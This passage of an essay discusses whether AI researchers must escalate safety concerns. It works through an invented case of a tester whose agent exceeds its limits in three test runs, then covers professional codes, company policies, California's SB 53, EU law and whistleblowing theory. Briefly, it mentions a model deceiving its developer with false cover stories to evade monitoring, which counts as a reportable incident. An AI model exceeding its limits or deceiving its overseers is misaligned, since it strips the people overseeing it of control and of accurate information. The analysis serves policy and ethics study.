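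A defender of balancing could reply that independence is itself one of the reasons to be weighed. A regulator who gives way whenever ministers press her will soon lose her authority over reactor operators too, and Keen could safely hold firm because Parliament was able to overrule her within weeks. With these reasons included, the balance may favour what she did. Russell anticipates this kind of reply and answers that, under the model, she would still be wrong to refuse to consider the isotopes. But he also concedes that we might judge the case differently if lawmakers had been unable to react quickly. So on his own account, Keen could ignore the isotopes partly because someone else could consider them.

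On the shielding model, Keen is not to blame, since she followed her mandate. But the model also excuses too many other people. Russell compares her with Nick Naylor, the tobacco lobbyist in the film *Thank You for Smoking*, who charms audiences and legislators without quite lying to them. Russell treats lobbying as a legitimate job, so on the shielding model nobody can fault Naylor for the harm that cigarettes do.

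Russell can use the filtering model to distinguish Keen's case from Naylor's. Keen's role required her to set the isotopes aside. Naylor's role permits him to set public health aside but doesn't require it, so people can still criticise him for using that permission at every opportunity. Russell can also use the model to explain how Keen and Parliament could both act properly while reaching opposite decisions on the same facts. But applying the model requires some way to tell which reasons a role excludes, and Russell offers no general method. Keen could point to a legal mandate, which most employees don't have.

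### The models applied to the invented researcher

The safety researcher in the invented case has three bad test runs, and her manager wants to retest after launch. She is deciding whether to write to the senior officer responsible for safety.

On the balancing model, she weighs the danger to users, her uncertainty about the runs, her manager's authority and the cost of a late release. Messaging the senior officer has little downside, so the reasons seem to favour it. But a tester who thinks the runs are probably harmless and a delay would cost tens of millions of dollars may decide to keep quiet.

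That reasoning is faulty even under the balancing model, because her message doesn't delay anything. The senior officer and the company's leaders will decide about the release, and they will weigh the downsides of delay. If she also weighs those downsides when deciding whether to tell them about her finding, they get counted twice, the first time by someone who knows little about the release schedule.

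On the shielding model, the tester's duty depends entirely on the company's rules. If they require testers to send such runs to the senior officer, she must do so, however expensive a delay would be. If they require her only to tell her manager, doing that fulfils her duty, and nobody can criticise her even if the agent later causes serious harm. She may weigh commercial delay only if the rules require it.

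The filtering model supports a position between these. Her manager has authority over her work, so his instruction can exclude some of her opinions, such as her view of which test the team should run next. In this respect it resembles the order to take the van. But it can't plausibly exclude a serious danger to users, so she should write to the senior officer and include her manager's view.

It is harder to establish whether the tester's role also excludes the cost of delay. Keen ran an independent regulator under a mandate set by law, whereas the tester works for the company whose product she is testing, so the argument has to rest on what her job is for. Russell thinks filters are especially valuable when they protect something that other decision-makers tend to overlook or underrate. Safety fits that description well in a company that is racing its competitors. Many people there already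 have reason to care about the schedule, and if the tester softens her findings because of it, the senior officer has no account of the danger that the schedule hasn't influenced. Her filter also does less damage than Keen's, because her message does not change the release date, whereas Keen's ruling kept a reactor closed while hospitals ran short of isotopes.

The tester should therefore ignore commercial delay when she judges how serious the runs are and decides whether to report them. She may consider it when she chooses how to help. For example, if a two-day retest would settle the question as well as a two-week one, she should propose the shorter test. If management asks her for an overall recommendation on the release, that broader task requires her to consider the effects of delay.

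Parliament had all the facts about Chalk River when it overruled Keen, but in the invented company, the people who are supposed to weigh danger against delay have never heard of the three runs. A tester can reasonably focus on safety alone only if someone else weighs the whole decision, and that person needs her findings to do it. Anyone who accepts the filtering model must therefore also accept a duty to escalate.

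### Five possible grounds for a duty in AI work

The models describe how having a role affects a person's decisions, but not why work at a frontier developer should include a duty to raise concerns. There are at least five possible grounds for this duty, and they don't apply equally to the two kinds of researcher.

| Possible ground | Capabilities researcher | Safety researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Consent to the job | Only as far as the terms he accepted cover reporting | Yes, since reporting what she finds is part of the work |
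| Special knowledge | Yes, when he has it | Yes, and she has it more often |
| Contribution to the danger | Yes, usually more than she does | Sometimes, as when her results help to justify a release |
| Public reliance | Weakly | Yes |
| Being the person assigned to look | Only if the company gives him such a task | Yes |

Consent is the ground Simmons would most easily accept, but it has a serious weakness here. The researcher makes her promise to her employer, and the employer can release her from it, just as a lender can forgive a debt. A manager who tells her to drop a safety concern may not have the authority to release her on the company's behalf, so she has a reason to check with someone more senior. But if the whole leadership tells her to drop it, her promise no longer explains why she should keep raising it.

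Special knowledge creates a natural duty, like the duty to warn someone about a poisoned drink. This duty doesn't depend on anybody's permission, so it applies to both kinds of researcher.

In *Morality and Role Obligations*, Moreau shows how an institution can also make a person's knowledge the basis of a role obligation. An army gives a commanding officer information about a mission that her soldiers lack, and expects them to obey her completely. Because the army has made them depend on her, she owes them more care than a well-informed bystander would.

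A frontier developer does something similar on a smaller scale when it shows test logs to only a few employees. This secrecy stops other people from discovering the danger themselves, which strengthens the duty of the employees who can see it. The argument also applies to a capabilities researcher if his team alone knows how it trained a model.

Capabilities researchers bear more responsibility for creating the danger. Someone who digs a hole in a pavement has to put a barrier round it, while a passer-by need only warn people. A researcher who helped to give an agent its new skills is closer to the digger. If someone asked him to pay for the damage, he could fairly object that hundreds of other people worked on the agent too, and that the company would have built it without him. But passing on a concern takes so little effort that a small share in creating the danger seems enough to require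 it. This duty comes from what he did, not from his position, so it continues after he resigns.

The case for public reliance depends on what reliance means. People depend on the testers at AI companies because the models can affect them and they can't see the test results. But few people have heard of these testers, and many distrust the companies, so they don't trust a tester as a patient trusts a doctor. Unlike Moreau's soldiers, they are under nobody's orders, and most can choose not to use the model. That makes their claim on the tester weaker but doesn't remove it, since an AI agent can harm people who have never used it.

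Her colleagues rely on her more directly. Collins points out in *Role Obligations to Alter Role Obligations* that nobody in a large organisation can know everything that everyone else is doing, so it is often reasonable to do one's own part and trust others to do theirs. A capabilities researcher does this when he gets on with his work because he believes the safety team will catch any serious fault. His trust is reasonable only while he has grounds for that belief. The capabilities researcher in the invented case heard about the three runs at lunch. If he also learns that her manager has put them off until after the launch, he can no longer assume that the system for catching faults is working, and he should at least ask whether the senior officer knows.

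The most important difference between the two researchers is that one has been assigned to look for faults. A natural duty to warn covers dangers that a person already knows about, whereas a tester must search for faults she has no particular reason to suspect. Once a company has a testing team, other staff also have less reason to check for themselves, and directors may take the team's silence as good news. A tester who keeps quiet can therefore leave people more misled than they would be if the company had no testers.

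This ground also makes the tester's duty harder to hand over to someone else. Moreau notes that the US army treats an officer's duty of care for her soldiers as "non-delegable", meaning that she keeps it even if somebody else is better placed to look after them. A tester commands nobody, so her duty is probably less strict. But mentioning three bad runs to colleagues over lunch clearly doesn't fulfil it, and telling her manager may not either, if she has reason to think he won't report them.

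Moreau adds that an officer who decides to stop fighting in an unjust war must still lead her soldiers to safety and explain her decision to them. By the same reasoning, a tester should make sure that someone responsible has her findings before she resigns.

A researcher's duties depend more on the assigned work than on the job title. If a company asks a capabilities researcher to spend a week trying to make an agent misbehave, he has a tester's duties for that week. A safety researcher who works only on theory and never examines a released model has fewer of those duties.

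### When the employer leaves reporting out of the job

An employer could try to avoid this by defining the tester's job narrowly. Her contract might require only that she run the tests and give the results to her manager.

This would remove some of her duties, such as looking for dangers outside the tests and following up on small faults after reporting them. But an AI company can't cancel the duty that comes with knowing about a serious danger, just as a bar owner can't cancel his staff's duty to warn a customer about poison by telling them their job is only to pour drinks. A narrow contract also doesn't make other people depend less on the tester if the company still tells them it tests its models thoroughly.

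Collins goes further and argues that the job itself can require an employee to challenge the way her employer has defined it. She distinguishes the demands other people impose on someone in a role from the role's fundamental demands, which follow from the basic purpose of the organisation. In one of her examples, a bank expects a financial adviser to steer customers into high-risk investments. The bank's basic purpose is to provide satisfactory financial services, so the adviser's fundamental duty is to give sound advice, and he should challenge the bank's expectation. He might start with his superiors or colleagues. In an extreme case he might blow the whistle, which on Collins's account would be part of his job.

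On this view, the tester has a duty to try to change her role as well as to report the three runs. She could ask the company to let testers write directly to the senior officer, which would also help with later findings.

It is hard to establish a frontier developer's basic purpose. Collins asks which purpose the organisation couldn't lose without becoming a different organisation, rather than taking its executives' word for it. She admits that the answer will often be open to dispute, as it certainly is here. One person might think that a developer that stopped caring about safety would have become a different organisation, while another would say it was the same company with worse priorities.

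If the purpose turned out to be profit, Collins has two replies. First, pursuing profit is legitimate only within a wider system that forbids things like fraud and theft, so those limits become part of every employee's role. Second, a company that can consider moral reasons must respect moral limits, which its employees then have to observe in their work. A follower of Simmons could answer that these duties now come from ordinary morality and hardly at all from the role. For a purely profit-seeking company, this seems right. Either way, the tester should report the danger, and the two sides disagree only about whether to call that part of her job.

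A company might also forbid its testers to bypass their managers. Russell thinks that breaking such a rule, if it is legitimate, is wrong in one way even when it is justified overall. The tester can limit that wrong by telling her manager what she is about to do and by going to the senior officer before she goes to anyone outside the company, since external disclosure needs a stronger justification.

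She might also worry about confidentiality. Russell discusses two New York lawyers who learned in 1973 that their client had murdered two missing teenagers. The lawyers found the bodies and kept the secret for months while the parents begged for news. Russell is inclined to think they were obliged to keep it. But those murders had already happened, and the American Bar Association's current rules allow lawyers to reveal client secrets to prevent "reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm". Three bad runs in 40 probably wouldn't meet that standard, but they don't need to, because a message to the company's own senior officer doesn't take any secret outside the company.

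## Do codes, company rules and laws oblige AI researchers to report dangers?

The researcher in the invented case may want to know whether a written rule requires her to write to the senior officer. A rule can impose a duty to report a danger, give her permission to report it without breaking a contract or a promise of confidentiality, or give her protection by forbidding her employer to punish her for reporting it.

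Most whistleblower laws protect people who choose to report dangers but don't require anyone to report them. Professional codes more often impose a duty to report, but they have the weakest penalties.

### Three professional codes

The 2018 code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society for people who work in computing, closely fits AI researchers' situation. It obliges computing professionals to report any signs of risk in a system that might lead to harm. It states that whistleblowing may be necessary if the people in charge don't act, but that careless reports also do harm and professionals should assess the situation first. Under another clause, professionals should take extraordinary care to find risks in machine-learning systems, and must tell the appropriate parties about any issue that might result in major risk. It doesn't name those parties. The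 code also allows professionals to disclose confidential evidence that someone has broken the law, an organisation's rules or the code itself, but only to appropriate authorities.

The ACM code contains both a duty and a permission, but it can't give a researcher much protection because it doesn't bind her employer. The ACM calls the booklet containing the code just a starting point, and invites people to send dilemmas from their work to its "Ask an Ethicist" blog.

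Members of the IEEE, the largest society of electrical and electronics engineers, promise to disclose promptly any factors that might endanger the public or the environment. This duty is very wide, with no minimum level of risk and no specified person or body to tell. Members also promise not to retaliate against anyone who reports a breach of the code, which would help the tester a little if her manager were a member.

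The code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) is more specific about when the duty begins. If someone overrules an engineer's judgment in circumstances that endanger life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate". The tester's manager has arguably overruled her by putting off the retest, but she doesn't yet know whether that endangers anyone.

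All three societies can discipline only their own members, and the worst they can do is expel them. An expelled AI researcher can carry on working, whereas an engineer who loses her state licence may no longer do work that requires one. State licensing boards enforce rules similar to the NSPE's, but hardly any AI researchers need a licence. The US had a licensing exam for software engineers for a few years, until the body that ran it dropped it in 2019 because so few people took it.

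### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

Brent Mittelstadt, who studies the ethics of data and AI at Oxford, argued in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019) that penalties are only part of this weakness. By then at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, many of which resembled those of medical ethics. He thought principles work in medicine because they have support that AI development lacks.

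Doctors and patients share an aim, the patient's health, and doctors have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests ahead of their own. AI developers work for companies whose interests can conflict with those of users and the public. Medicine's long history has produced detailed standards of what a good doctor does, while AI developers come from many disciplines and have no such tradition. Hospitals use tested methods, such as ethics committees, to turn principles into decisions, but developers had few such methods. A doctor who falls short may also face a malpractice suit or lose the right to practise.

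The third of these gaps, in methods, has narrowed the most since 2019. Frontier developers now test their models for dangerous abilities and publish frameworks that connect the results to safeguards. The frameworks are still weak by the standards of other dangerous industries. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve of them against 65 criteria based on risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came top with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Much of the shortfall is therefore not due to the immaturity of the science.

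Companies have become more accountable because they now face fines under laws like California's, but accountability for individuals has barely changed. A tester who hides a bad result may lose her job, but no licensing board can stop her from taking the same job at a competitor, and she owes the public no fiduciary duty. The mass letters of 2024 and 2026 suggest that a shared professional norm may be forming, but nobody has the authority to enforce it.

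Katyal, in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, placed more hope in private industry. She was writing mainly about discrimination by algorithms, when legislators were reluctant to act and trade secrecy kept outsiders from inspecting the systems. She proposed codes of conduct, impact statements and legal protection for whistleblowers. Combining codes with legal protection makes sense, because an employee who follows a code by speaking up can still be fired for it.

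### An experiment on the ACM code

Even without penalties, a code might change what people do by reminding them of a duty at the right moment. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested this on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers recruited in the US, each with at least five years' experience.

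Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it was based on the ACM code, showed them a short version and linked to the full text. Everyone then considered 11 situations, most based on real dilemmas, and in each one chose between two actions or said they were unsure. One situation was about the responsibility to report.

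The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations for either students or professionals. The result held when the researchers counted only students who had opened the full code or spent at least thirty seconds on the page describing the company.

This is decent evidence against a large effect, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. In the situation about reporting, 71% of the professionals who had seen the code chose the more popular answer, compared with 59% of those who hadn't. Among students, the figures were 79% and 68%. If the two groups are combined, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in eleven, so we would expect about one such gap by chance across the 11 situations. A much larger study could show whether this gap was real.

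An effect of the code was also harder to detect because the control group had just heard that their employer cared about ethics. Nobody risked a job or a bonus, so the study provides little evidence about whether a code gives people the courage to report.

A more encouraging result came from a situation that resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's software reduced a car's emissions only when it detected an inspection. Nineteen students recognised the story, and none of them said they would write such software. The students who didn't mention it were significantly more willing. Perhaps students who follow the news are more scrupulous anyway, but stories about real engineers may work better than lists of principles. McNamara and colleagues also note that engineers at Volkswagen objected to management but did not take their concerns to the authorities.

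### What the companies ask of their staff

Unlike a professional society, an employer can make reporting a condition of the job. The rules that the leading developers have published mostly don't do this.

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, a few months after the dispute over its non-disparagement terms. The policy gives staff an anonymous hotline and forbids retaliation. Under the April 2025 version of the company's Preparedness Framework, any employee can use the policy to raise concerns about possible violations of the framework or about how the company carries it out. Employees are allowed to report violations but aren't required to.

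Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has taken a similar approach. Since 2024 the company has promised staff a process for anonymously telling the Responsible Scaling Officer about possible breaches. It has also promised to protect them from retaliation, to let them go to the board when the concern is about the officer, and not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that would stop people from raising safety concerns in public. Its September 2026 rule on sharing information with METR comes closer to a duty, but it concerns what to do when an outside evaluator is working in the company. A tester could follow it fully without ever taking a finding to a senior colleague.

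In its general code of conduct, which covers Google DeepMind's employees, Google tells staff to speak up if they see something they think isn't right, and it can discipline or dismiss people who break the code. On paper, this requires employees to speak up rather than just permitting it. But the instruction is so broad that a manager could hardly use it to dismiss a tester for mistaking three odd test runs for noise.

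A useful duty would be much narrower. It might require testers to tell a named officer within two days whenever an agent exceeds its limits during a run. Companies may have unpublished internal procedures like this, and a tester's contract would normally oblige her to follow them, but her employer could release her from that duty.

A large developer now breaks California law if it fails to comply with its own published framework, so a promise in that document to escalate certain results would bind the company. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises the frameworks as vague. Where one lets the company act "as appropriate", an employee will struggle to tell whether the company has complied, and so whether she has a violation to report.

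### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, grew partly out of work by an expert group convened by the governor. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) presented whistleblower protection as a way for the public to learn more than developers choose to disclose. The act follows this reasoning in treating employees as a source of information and giving them rights, while placing nearly all its duties on companies.

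The act defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the heavier duties apply only to large developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

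A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring is one kind of critical safety incident, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. If the false cover stories that Mills's sources described met both conditions, the company had 15 days to report them.

SB 53 sets no deadline for employees to report dangers they notice. It requires companies to give staff notice of their "rights and responsibilities" under its whistleblower section, but that section doesn't require employees to report anything.

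The strongest rights go to a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". She may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. She may report it to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. If she has reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, the company may not punish her for reporting it or hold her to a contract that forbids reporting it.

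Other employees have narrower protection. California's general whistleblower law protects them if they report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law, which now includes a breach of SB 53. A capabilities researcher would therefore be protected if he reported that his company had published a misleading account of its tests. He would probably have no protection for reporting a model he thought was dangerous if the company had complied with every rule.

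This resembles the distinction between someone whose job is to look for faults and someone who comes across one. But under the law, the safety researcher is freer to speak than her colleague because she has more protection, and she has no greater duty to do so.

It is unclear which employees SB 53's whistleblower protections cover. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can count as a critical safety incident, so a broad reading would cover anyone who works on information security. A narrow reading would cover only members of the safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide, and until one does, an employee whose status is unclear can't be sure before she reports a danger that the law protects her.

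SB 53 also requires large developers to run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation and what it has done, and share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. It need not share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing. The quarterly sharing addresses one weakness in the invented company, where the director hears only that testing is complete.

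### The gaps in the Californian law

The biggest limitation is the definition of catastrophic risk. It covers only dangers that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as give expert help with a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. LawAI observes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently fall short, whereas New York's general law protects people who warn of significant harm to even one person. Testers usually find odd behaviour long before anyone can estimate how many deaths it might cause, so the employees who could warn earliest will find it hardest to know whether the law covers them.

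These provisions do not cover contractors unless a court decides that they are really employees. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that early drafts covered contractors, directors and corporate officers, and that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. An analysis for the California Legislature says that contractors were removed in late changes to the bill. LawAI thinks the exclusion matters because developers often hire contractors to attack and evaluate their models, which is the work most likely to uncover a danger.

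SB 53 also protects reports to only a short list of recipients, which includes neither journalists nor outside evaluators. It might therefore protect the concerns Tomek Korbak raised inside OpenAI before it fired him, but not what he told METR.

A fired employee who used a protected channel has an advantage in court. Under the Labor Code, as published on FindLaw, she must show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in her firing. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. Without a rule like this, an employer could defeat many claims by pointing to some other complaint about the employee.

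In one such case, in January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, cite the case to show how hard it is to prove retaliation. The shift in the burden of proof was already law in California. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover child-safety concerns, so she would probably have had to show that she had reported a breach of the law.

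Lawyers disagree about what an employee who wins in court could recover. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the act for leaving out compensatory and punitive damages and expects litigation over the remedies. LawAI expects an employee who sues to be entitled to damages under existing Californian law. Under the act, its remedies add to those available elsewhere, which favours LawAI's reading, but the courts haven't settled the question. The state's own penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which would hardly affect a company with $500 million in revenue. The penalty when a large developer breaks its own framework is up to $1 million.

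### Other states and the federal bills

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety plans and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits of developers' compliance, which will take place every year from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*. The laws of California, New York and Illinois place these duties on companies, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

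Staff in New York and Illinois can also rely on general whistleblower laws, which protect people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Unlike California's whistleblower law for AI, these laws set no minimum number of deaths. New York's law also covers contractors. A tester in New York with three worrying runs may therefore be better protected than one in San Francisco. Connecticut has taken a narrower approach than the other three states. Tam describes its law as focusing on internal channels for reporting risks and on protection for whistleblowers.

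Congress has not passed a national equivalent. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any one senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

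The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report breaches of federal law, security weaknesses that might let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety. This would deal with the problem that Sayidali and colleagues see in ordinary whistleblower law. Laws that protect only reports of illegal conduct were of little use to the people who signed the Right to Warn letter in 2024, because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. Like SB 53, the bill would leave it to the employee to decide whether to report.

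Anthropic has shared a competing draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the draft would protect whistleblowers and override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. It would also require outside evaluators to report any imminent risk of the kinds it lists to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours. An outside evaluator who found the three runs and judged that they showed such a risk would therefore have to report them. The draft would protect the developer's own tester if she reported the same runs, but would not require her to.

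### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places the main duties on companies too. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The act gives employees no personal duty to report anything.

A separate law, the Whistleblower Directive of 2019, does protect them. The AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the act itself, and this protection has applied since 2 August 2026. The AI Office had already opened an online tool in November 2025, through which people with a professional connection to a model provider can report suspected breaches anonymously and answer follow-up questions.

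The directive covers far more people than SB 53. It protects contractors, shareholders, directors, job applicants and former staff. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation over the report. LawAI notes that relatives have no such protection in California, where both members of a couple often work in AI and an employer could pressure one through the other.

Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Member states are supposed to encourage people to try that channel first, but an employee may go straight to the authorities without losing her protection. She may go public if the authorities don't act in time, or if she has reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest.

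Her report must concern an actual or reasonably suspected breach of EU law. In practice, this may be only slightly more restrictive than SB 53, which lets a covered employee report a danger that breaks no law. The AI Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a provider that ignores a serious one is probably breaking the act. The directive also treats technically lawful conduct as a breach if it defeats the purpose of a rule. Much still depends on how each country writes the directive into national law.

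### Two jobs with a legal duty to escalate

Legislators and regulators can impose personal duties to report. US securities rules known as Part 205 impose such a duty on lawyers who represent companies with publicly traded securities before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

A lawyer who learns of credible evidence of a material violation, such as a serious fraud on investors, must promptly report it to the company's chief legal officer, or to both that officer and the chief executive. The chief legal officer must then look into it. If the lawyer doesn't receive an appropriate response within a reasonable time, she must go to the board's audit committee, another committee of independent directors or the full board. Part 205 doesn't require her to report outside the company, but it allows her to reveal confidential information to the SEC in some circumstances, such as to prevent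 a violation that would seriously injure investors. A lawyer who breaks the rules can face civil penalties and lose the right to practise before the SEC.

The rules are different for junior lawyers, who fulfil their duty by reporting to a supervisor. The duty to go further then passes to the supervisor. A junior lawyer who reasonably believes that the supervisor hasn't met that duty may report to someone higher. In the invented case, a rule like this would excuse the tester once she had told her manager, and would put the manager in breach if he didn't pass the result on. That is a sensible way to allocate a legal penalty, because it punishes the person with more authority. But the senior officer still wouldn't learn of the three runs if neither of them took the matter further.

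For decades, Part 21 of the US nuclear safety rules has required plant operators and their suppliers to have procedures for evaluating any deviation from the technical requirements for a part or service. They have 60 days to find out whether the deviation could create a substantial safety hazard. If they need longer, they must send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission an interim report. When an evaluation finds a defect, the company must inform a director or responsible officer within five working days. That person must notify the regulator within two days, unless he actually knows that someone else already has. If he knowingly fails to do so, he personally faces a civil penalty.

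An ordinary engineer at the plant doesn't have this personal duty to notify the regulator. She may do so, and a separate federal law protects her from retaliation if she does. In the nuclear industry, the duty with the heaviest personal penalty falls on someone senior enough to act.

AI testers could have such rules even though nobody has defined a defective model. A nuclear engineer doesn't have to know that a deviation from a part's written specification is dangerous before starting the procedure, because the evaluation is meant to find that out. In the invented case, the three strange runs in 40 could mean almost anything, but they also depart from a written requirement, so a company could record them, evaluate them and inform an officer in the same way. It would need to move faster than the nuclear industry, because 60 days is too long when the release is nine days away.

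The actual-knowledge exception would also help when the tester is unsure whether somebody else has already told the senior officer. Under a rule like Part 21, the person with the duty is excused only if he knows, rather than suspects, that the report has been made.

### What the rules mean for the invented researcher

Suppose her company is a large frontier developer, she is a covered employee in California, and a colleague with the same findings works at the company's office in an EU country. The table shows how the main AI laws treat their options.

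| Option | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing more | No penalty under SB 53 | No penalty under the AI Act |
| Write to the senior officer | Protected if she reasonably suspects a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law | Protected if she reasonably suspects a breach of the AI Act |
| Go to an authority | Same test, for the state Attorney General or a federal authority | Same test, for a national authority or the AI Office |
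| Go to a journalist | No protection under SB 53 | Protected in an emergency, if the authorities have failed to act, or if reporting to them would be risky or pointless |

Her contract may oblige her to do more than these laws do, depending on the company's procedures. If she belongs to the ACM, its code also obliges her to report a major risk to the appropriate parties. Those probably include others besides a manager who has put the matter off until after the launch.

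Her protection in California is less secure than it might appear from the table. Three unexplained runs don't give her reasonable cause to believe that the agent could kill 50 people. She has a better argument if the company promises in its framework to review safety results before a release. Launching without examining the runs could then violate the framework and therefore SB 53, and any employee may report a violation of that law. She should therefore read the framework before writing her message and mention any such promise.

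She may use the anonymous channel if she believes in good faith that there is a catastrophic danger or a breach. But LawAI points out that protection against retaliation requires reasonable cause, which is a higher standard. So few people know about the runs that the company could easily guess who she was, and she might then have no claim under SB 53 even though she had used the channel properly.

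Her colleague in Europe can argue that the company is about to break its duty to assess systemic risks, which the directive treats as a potential breach, and he can report it directly to the AI Office. Going to the press would be much riskier. The authorities normally have three months to respond, which would end long after the launch, so he would probably have to show an imminent danger to the public. Nobody yet knows whether the agent only opened a harmless file.

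The Californian researcher could also send a report to the AI Office, but foreign regulators aren't on SB 53's list of protected recipients. She may not need a statute to send a message to her own senior officer, because passing on test results is an ordinary part of her work. Unless the company has forbidden testers to bypass their managers, she doesn't need anyone's permission to send it.

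## When must a researcher take a concern outside the company?

Suppose the tester writes to the senior officer, who decides to launch on schedule anyway. The tester can still take the three runs to the board. If the directors agree with the officer, the tester can raise the concern only with outsiders, such as regulators, legislators and journalists.

Telling people outside the company needs a stronger justification than sending an internal message. The researcher would be passing on information her employer shared in confidence, and the recipients may not know how to read a test log. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) identifies disclosure to the public through the media as the kind that raises the most ethical questions. An employee might also be allowed to disclose a danger without being obliged to, so a theory of disclosure has to explain both the permission and the duty.

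### De George's five conditions

The philosopher Richard De George gave the best-known answer. He developed it while discussing the Ford Pinto, a car of the 1970s whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, reproduces his wording, which comes to this:

| Condition | What it adds |
|---|---|
| The product will do serious and considerable harm | Needed for permission |
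| The employee has told her superiors | Needed for permission |
| Her immediate superiors haven't satisfied her, and she has exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board | Needed for permission |
| She has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right and the company is wrong | Also needed for a duty |
| She has strong evidence that going public will in fact prevent the harm | Also needed for a duty |

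An employee who meets the first three conditions may go public. If she meets all five, she must.

The requirement to try internal channels gives the company a chance to fix the fault and colleagues a chance to point out something the researcher has missed. The last two conditions mean she has no duty to make a large personal sacrifice that would achieve nothing. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?*, part of a course that teaches engineers these conditions, notes that unjustified disclosure may harm the organisation and that people who disclose often make huge personal sacrifices.

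De George called his conditions a rule of thumb, and they work well as one. But his distinction between permitted and required disclosure is odd. An employee who meets only the first three conditions is permitted to go public, even though she may have no good evidence that doing so will help anyone and it will almost certainly hurt her employer. If preventing harm is what justifies disclosure, it is hard to see why hers is permitted.

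### Davis's three paradoxes

Michael Davis made the most influential attack on this approach, which he called the standard theory. In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), he argued that the theory conflicts with what we know about actual whistleblowers and that there are too many exceptions for the rule to hold. He described three paradoxes.

His paradox of burden concerns the sacrifices whistleblowers make. According to the blog Ethics Sage, the standard theory rests on the idea that people must prevent serious harm to others if they can do so with little sacrifice. A passer-by must pull a drowning child out of a shallow pond, but few people think he must jump into a flooded river. Whistleblowing is usually more like jumping into the river, because whistleblowers lose jobs and friends. A principle that requires only small sacrifices therefore can't explain why they would have a duty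 to speak.

The paradox of missing harm is that many well-known whistleblowers had no serious harm to prevent. They exposed fraud, lies or a cover-up, sometimes after the damage had happened. A defender of the standard theory can call a false record a harm, but Davis replied that "harm" would then mean little more than "moral wrong".

Whistleblowers seldom prevent the harm they warn about, and they could rarely have had strong evidence beforehand that they would. This is known as the paradox of failure. If such evidence is necessary for a duty to blow the whistle, as in De George's last condition, then hardly anyone has ever had that duty.

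The paradox of burden is a serious problem only if the duty is a bystander's. De George was writing about engineers, who accept responsibility for public safety when they take the job, so a defender of his theory could say they owe more than a bystander does. The paradox of failure is harder to answer. A defender can accept that duties to go public are very rare, and that most whistleblowers did something admirable that they had no duty to do. This is consistent, but it makes the theory much less useful to an employee who wants to know what she must do.

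### Complicity as the source of the duty

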